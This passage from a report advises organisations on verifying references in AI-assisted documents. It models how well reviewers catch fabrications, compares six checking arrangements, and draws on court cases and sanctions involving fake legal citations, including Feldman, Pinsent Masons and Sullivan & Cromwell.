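Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of fabricated references. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of the fabrications get past both (0.20 × 0.20). More get through if both reviewers rely on the same tool. Suppose a citation checker flags 70 per cent of the fabrications, and each reviewer independently finds a third of the rest by reading. Each reviewer still catches 80 per cent, but about 13 per cent get past both (0.30 × 2/3 × 2/3) because the checker misses the same 30 per cent for each of them.

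Reviewers can also put in less effort because they know others are reviewing too, as Poulton did. The table applies different assumptions to 100 reports with 40 references each, where 5 per cent of the references, or 200 in total, are fabricated.

| Reviewers | Fabrications that survive | Number left in 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One, catching 80% | 20% | 40 |
| Two, independent, each catching 80% | 4% | 8 |
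| Two, each catching 80%, with the same tool | 13% | 27 |
| One careful, then one who catches a fifth of what is left | 16% | 32 |
| Two who each relax and catch 50% | 25% | 50 |

In the last row, two reviewers leave more fabrications in place than one careful reviewer would. This happens whenever each of the two catches less than about 55 per cent of the fabrications.

A reviewer who only reads the draft will probably catch fewer than 80 per cent of the errors. Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed about 65 per cent of the planted errors, and two independent reviewers with that miss rate would still leave 42 per cent undetected. The rate may be different for false references, or for reviewers who look up every source. The doctors' high miss rate is a reason to define the reviewer's task as opening the sources rather than reading the report.

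The claims about time pressure in the court cases are weak evidence. Feldman said he was short of time, and a lawyer in another case mentioned her firm's rapidly growing caseload, but both were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them. In the Pinsent Masons case, ten days passed between the court's question and the false answer, so a lack of time can hardly explain why nobody looked up the rule. The expectation that someone else had looked it up explains more, since Poulton gave that as her reason for looking only briefly.

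A manager can make two checks more independent by giving the second person a list of sources without the first person's ticks and asking them to use a different database. Alternatively, one person can confirm that every source exists while the other reads the passages behind the claims. This avoids duplicate work and makes each person solely responsible for one task, but neither task gets a second check.

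### Six ways to organise the work

Most organisations will need to combine several of the arrangements below. The time estimates assume 40 references and three minutes to look up each one. Finding and reading the relevant passage in a long source can take much longer.

| Arrangement | Who does what | When | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author checks everything | The author opens every source | Before anyone else sees the draft | 2 hours per report |
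| Separate source checker | A colleague who did not write the draft opens every source again | After the author's check, before final editing | 2 more hours per report |
| Second-line sampling | Someone outside the team rechecks a few references from many reports | Monthly | 5 hours for 100 references |
| Review graded by risk | A senior person decides which documents or claims need a second check | Once, with regular revisions | Several hours to set up, then less checking overall |
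| Named signatory | A senior person reads the record of checks and reopens a few sources | Immediately before release | 15 to 30 minutes per report |
| Approved tool with locked settings | An administrator fixes the configuration and tests it | Before use and after every vendor change | An afternoon for a small test |

**The author checks everything.** Sullivan & Cromwell's manual required this, and Pinsent Masons' AI policy made users responsible for fact-checking all output. This check takes the least work because the author knows what each source was supposed to show. It is also the easiest to skip without anyone noticing, as happened at both firms. A claims table with page numbers makes skipping it harder to hide, because the author has to open the source to find the page.

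**Separate source checker.** Sullivan & Cromwell's review of citations is a documented example of a separate check, and its failure shows that a second stage depends on the instructions for it. The checker needs the list of sources, enough time, and the authority to hold up the document. In the analyst's firm, a junior colleague could do the checking if the head of research agreed in advance that no report would go out with an unresolved source.

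**Second-line sampling.** Checking a sample of references is a poor way to clean up one document but a much better way to find out whether authors are doing their checks. If two of a report's 40 references are fabricated, checking ten at random has only a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking five references from each of 20 reports gives a sample of 100. If 5 per cent of all references were fabricated, the chance of finding none in that sample would be below 1 per cent, assuming independence. Neither Sullivan & Cromwell's letter nor PwC's statement mentions internal sampling. The nearest documented example is GPTZero's investigations, in which software selected suspicious citations and a person checked them, but this happened after publication.

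England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has proposed stricter rules for trial witness statements than for lawyers' written arguments. A company could similarly match review to risk by requiring a second check for anything that goes to a client, a court or a patient, and letting authors check their own internal notes.

People may misjudge which documents are risky. Pinsent Masons' letter concerned an uncontested administrative application, which would get the lowest grade under most schemes. Mullen considered the court especially exposed in such applications because there is no opponent to point out an error. Another English case, reported in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt* (2026), began as a small claim about the return of goods, and the solicitors filed three documents with incorrect citations. The grade should therefore depend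 on both how much harm an error could do and whether anyone else is likely to catch it.

**Named signatory.** A signature helps if the person signing has seen evidence of the checks. Cottee was a partner with more than 25 years' experience, but his approval rested on the draft alone. The analyst's head of research could instead sign a note such as this invented one:

> I read the claims table on 30 November. The analyst opened all 12 sources, and a colleague reopened the four behind the executive summary. I reopened two more. One market-share estimate comes from a press release, and we label it as such. I approve publication.

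The note takes a few minutes to write, but its author cannot truthfully sign it without knowing who checked what. The note also leaves the analyst responsible for her own work. If everyone treats the signatory as the real reviewer, people may do the earlier checks less carefully.

A firm can approve an AI tool and lock its settings so that staff do not have to remember which options to choose. For reports with citations, an administrator could allow only a large model with high reasoning effort, turn on search where the product permits it, and distribute the corrected template as a shared agent that ordinary users cannot edit. The firm would also know which configuration it had tested.

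None of the firms in these cases has documented such a lock. Sullivan & Cromwell gave lawyers access to the tools only after verifying their training, but its letter describes no control over models or search. Pinsent Masons was piloting one AI program, which did not prevent the error, but the firm could use the program's records to reconstruct what had happened. Feldman used several products, some with AI features, so the court had only his inconsistent explanations.

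Locked settings also have drawbacks. Someone who needs a quick rewrite has to wait for a slow model, and staff who find the approved tool too restrictive may turn to personal accounts, which leave the firm no record. The head of research could allow a second, faster configuration for text without factual claims. She also needs to know who can grant exceptions and who will retest the tool when the vendor changes the model without changing its name. Locking the settings cannot make people open the sources, and Lawyer A ignored repeated advice to do so.

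### Duties to verify and certify

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a document to an American federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. By that standard, Feldman would have broken the rule even if all his citations had been real.

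To punish him on her own initiative, Failla also had to find bad faith. It was enough that he knew AI was very likely to produce false citations when used his way and avoided finding out whether it had, even without proof that he knew the cases were false. Training that warns staff about fabricated cases may therefore make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

A review rule limited to AI output is too narrow. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit appeals court in Chicago decided on 30 March 2026, a lawyer's brief cited two non-existent cases and an invented quotation. She denied using AI and said she had presumably pasted the passage from an older brief, which she could not find. If that is true, a policy of checking AI-generated text would not have applied to her. Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Admonishes DC Lawyer Over Nonexistent Case Cites* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit,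 another appeals court, similarly called that month for diligence in preparing and reviewing briefs, whether or not lawyers use AI.

The judges in *Dec* admonished the lawyer but imposed no further penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) gives their reasons: the errors were unintentional, she was contrite, and the false cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. According to Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026), the same court sanctioned the lawyer in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, where about half of the cited cases either did not exist or were wrongly labelled as the court's own decisions.

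The *Dec* judges also criticised the opposing lawyers, "albeit to a lesser degree", for missing the false citations. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, consider this remark arguably non-binding. They doubt that Rule 11 would support sanctions against lawyers who failed to notice an opponent's false citations, unless those lawyers had repeated the false cases in their own documents.

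Missing an opponent's errors can still harm a client. In a California case that Hoffee and Berman describe, one side's lawyer drafted an order that relied on the other side's invented cases, and the judge approved it. When the lawyer's client appealed, the court agreed that relying on the cases had been an error but ruled that the client had lost the right to complain. According to the ABA Journal, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations and objected to being left as the last check.

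In England and Wales, the main authority is *Ayinde* (2025), which Mullen quotes. It requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database, before advising a client or addressing a court. The duty also covers anyone who relies on another person's research. IBA's *UK judge warns lawyers about risks of AI use in court* describes *Al-Haroun*, which the court heard with *Ayinde*. A solicitor had relied on his client's research without verifying it, and 18 of the authorities did not exist.

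*Ayinde* also requires managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and courts may ask in later cases whether they did. Under the solicitors' code of conduct, supervisors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. A written policy is therefore a weak defence for a firm if nobody has tested whether staff follow it.

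The Civil Justice Council consulted from 17 February to 14 April 2026 on whether to add specific rules for AI. The working group's main proposals vary by type of document:

| Document | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Statements of case and written arguments | No AI declaration if a named legal representative takes professional responsibility |
| Witness statements for trial | A declaration that AI did not generate the content |
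| Experts' reports | A stronger statement of truth that covers the use of AI |
| Lists of disclosed documents | No requirement to describe the use of AI |

Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* describes the first proposal and the one for witness statements. The Law Gazette reports the proposal for stronger statements of truth, and the Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) covers disclosure lists. These were proposals for consultation, not binding rules. The council also asked whether people would prefer lawyers to declare any use of AI in their written arguments.

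Unlike a declaration of AI use, naming a responsible person also covers fabricated text that someone copied from an old document. A declaration would tell the reader more about how the lawyer produced the document, but many lawyers might soon attach the same wording to every document. Neither proposal would require lawyers to disclose which model they used, the effort level or whether search was on.

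The duties of consultants who publish a market report come mainly from the client contract, the general law on negligent or misleading statements, and any professional body they belong to. They make no certification to a court. A client who wants every source opened should put that in the contract, preferably with the right to see the claims table.

### When an error gets out

An organisation also needs to decide in advance who will investigate a reported fabrication. Pinsent Masons left the first reply to the people who had written and approved the letter. Lawyer A used the same AI tool again, and the resulting letter described the false rule to the court as a "summary conclusion" from several real ones. Poulton approved it without finding out how Lawyer A had produced the text, and nobody referred it to Cottee.

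Mullen found the second letter misleading too. He suggested that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have required only that its clients did not pay for the letter. Instead, the firm referred itself to the solicitors' regulator, agreed to pay its former clients' additional costs and received a public admonishment. Mullen decided not to pursue contempt proceedings.

Other courts have treated a poor explanation as part of the offence. The Fifth Circuit (2026) sanctioned a lawyer for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming when asked about it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Oregon judge fined another lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and for a lack of candour and apology. A New York judge had put the usual range of fines at $1,500 to $5,000.

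Sullivan & Cromwell's response is a better model. Andrew Dietderich, who signed the letter, learned of the errors on a Thursday evening and wrote to the court on Saturday. He listed every correction, acknowledged AI's part in the errors, took responsibility and thanked the opposing firm. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case. For the analyst's firm, the equivalent would be to give the complaint to someone who had not worked on the report, save the chat before anyone could delete it, and recheck every other source in the report.

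### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The strongest practical objection to checking every reference is that it uses up the time AI saves. Suppose a tool saves an analyst six hours on a report with 40 references. If each reference takes three minutes to check, one full check takes two hours and reduces the saving to four. A second full check reduces it to two. At nine minutes per reference, a single full check takes all six hours.

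AI drafts saved doctors no time in one trial, but Vincent AI made law students more productive in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, without a clear rise in hallucinations. So an AI tool can save time and still support reliable work, at least when it links to the cases it cites. Managers would need to know how long checking takes, but neither result separates that time from the rest of the work.

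The objection also depends on what counts as time saved. An analyst who writes a report without AI normally finds and reads her sources. If the six hours include that reading, the tool has postponed part of the work. Failla made the same point about Feldman's elaborate plan for verifying citations in future, saying that most lawyers "simply call this 'conducting legal research.'"

Some costs of not checking are known. In October 2026, Judge Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported his false citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10 per cent, largely because Feldman had limited means, and left the expenses unchanged. The lawyer had therefore requested $42,090 in fees, or 73.2 hours at $575 an hour, for the investigation and the fee claim.

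Looking up Feldman's 60 cases at three minutes each would have taken three hours. Reading each for 20 minutes would have taken 20 hours, still well under the 73 hours in the fee award. Most unchecked documents never lead to a fee award, so this does not prove that checking always saves time. Counting only those 73 hours, three-hour checks would save as much time as they take if they prevented one such award in about every 24 documents. The calculation leaves out Feldman's own time, his reputation and his client's defeat, all of which favour checking.

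A full check is less worthwhile when little depends on the text. If the analyst asks for ten ideas to discuss at a meeting, looking up every factual aside would waste the morning. She can mark the list as unchecked and make sure nobody copies from it into a report. For a report she has to sign, she can save more time by using fewer sources, as her new template allows.

At Pinsent Masons, checking the rule would have saved time almost immediately. Lawyer A's chats with the tool ran to 59 pages, while the rule was available free on a government website. One of the tool's last answers before Lawyer A sent the letter included the advice that checking the rule there would take only a few minutes.
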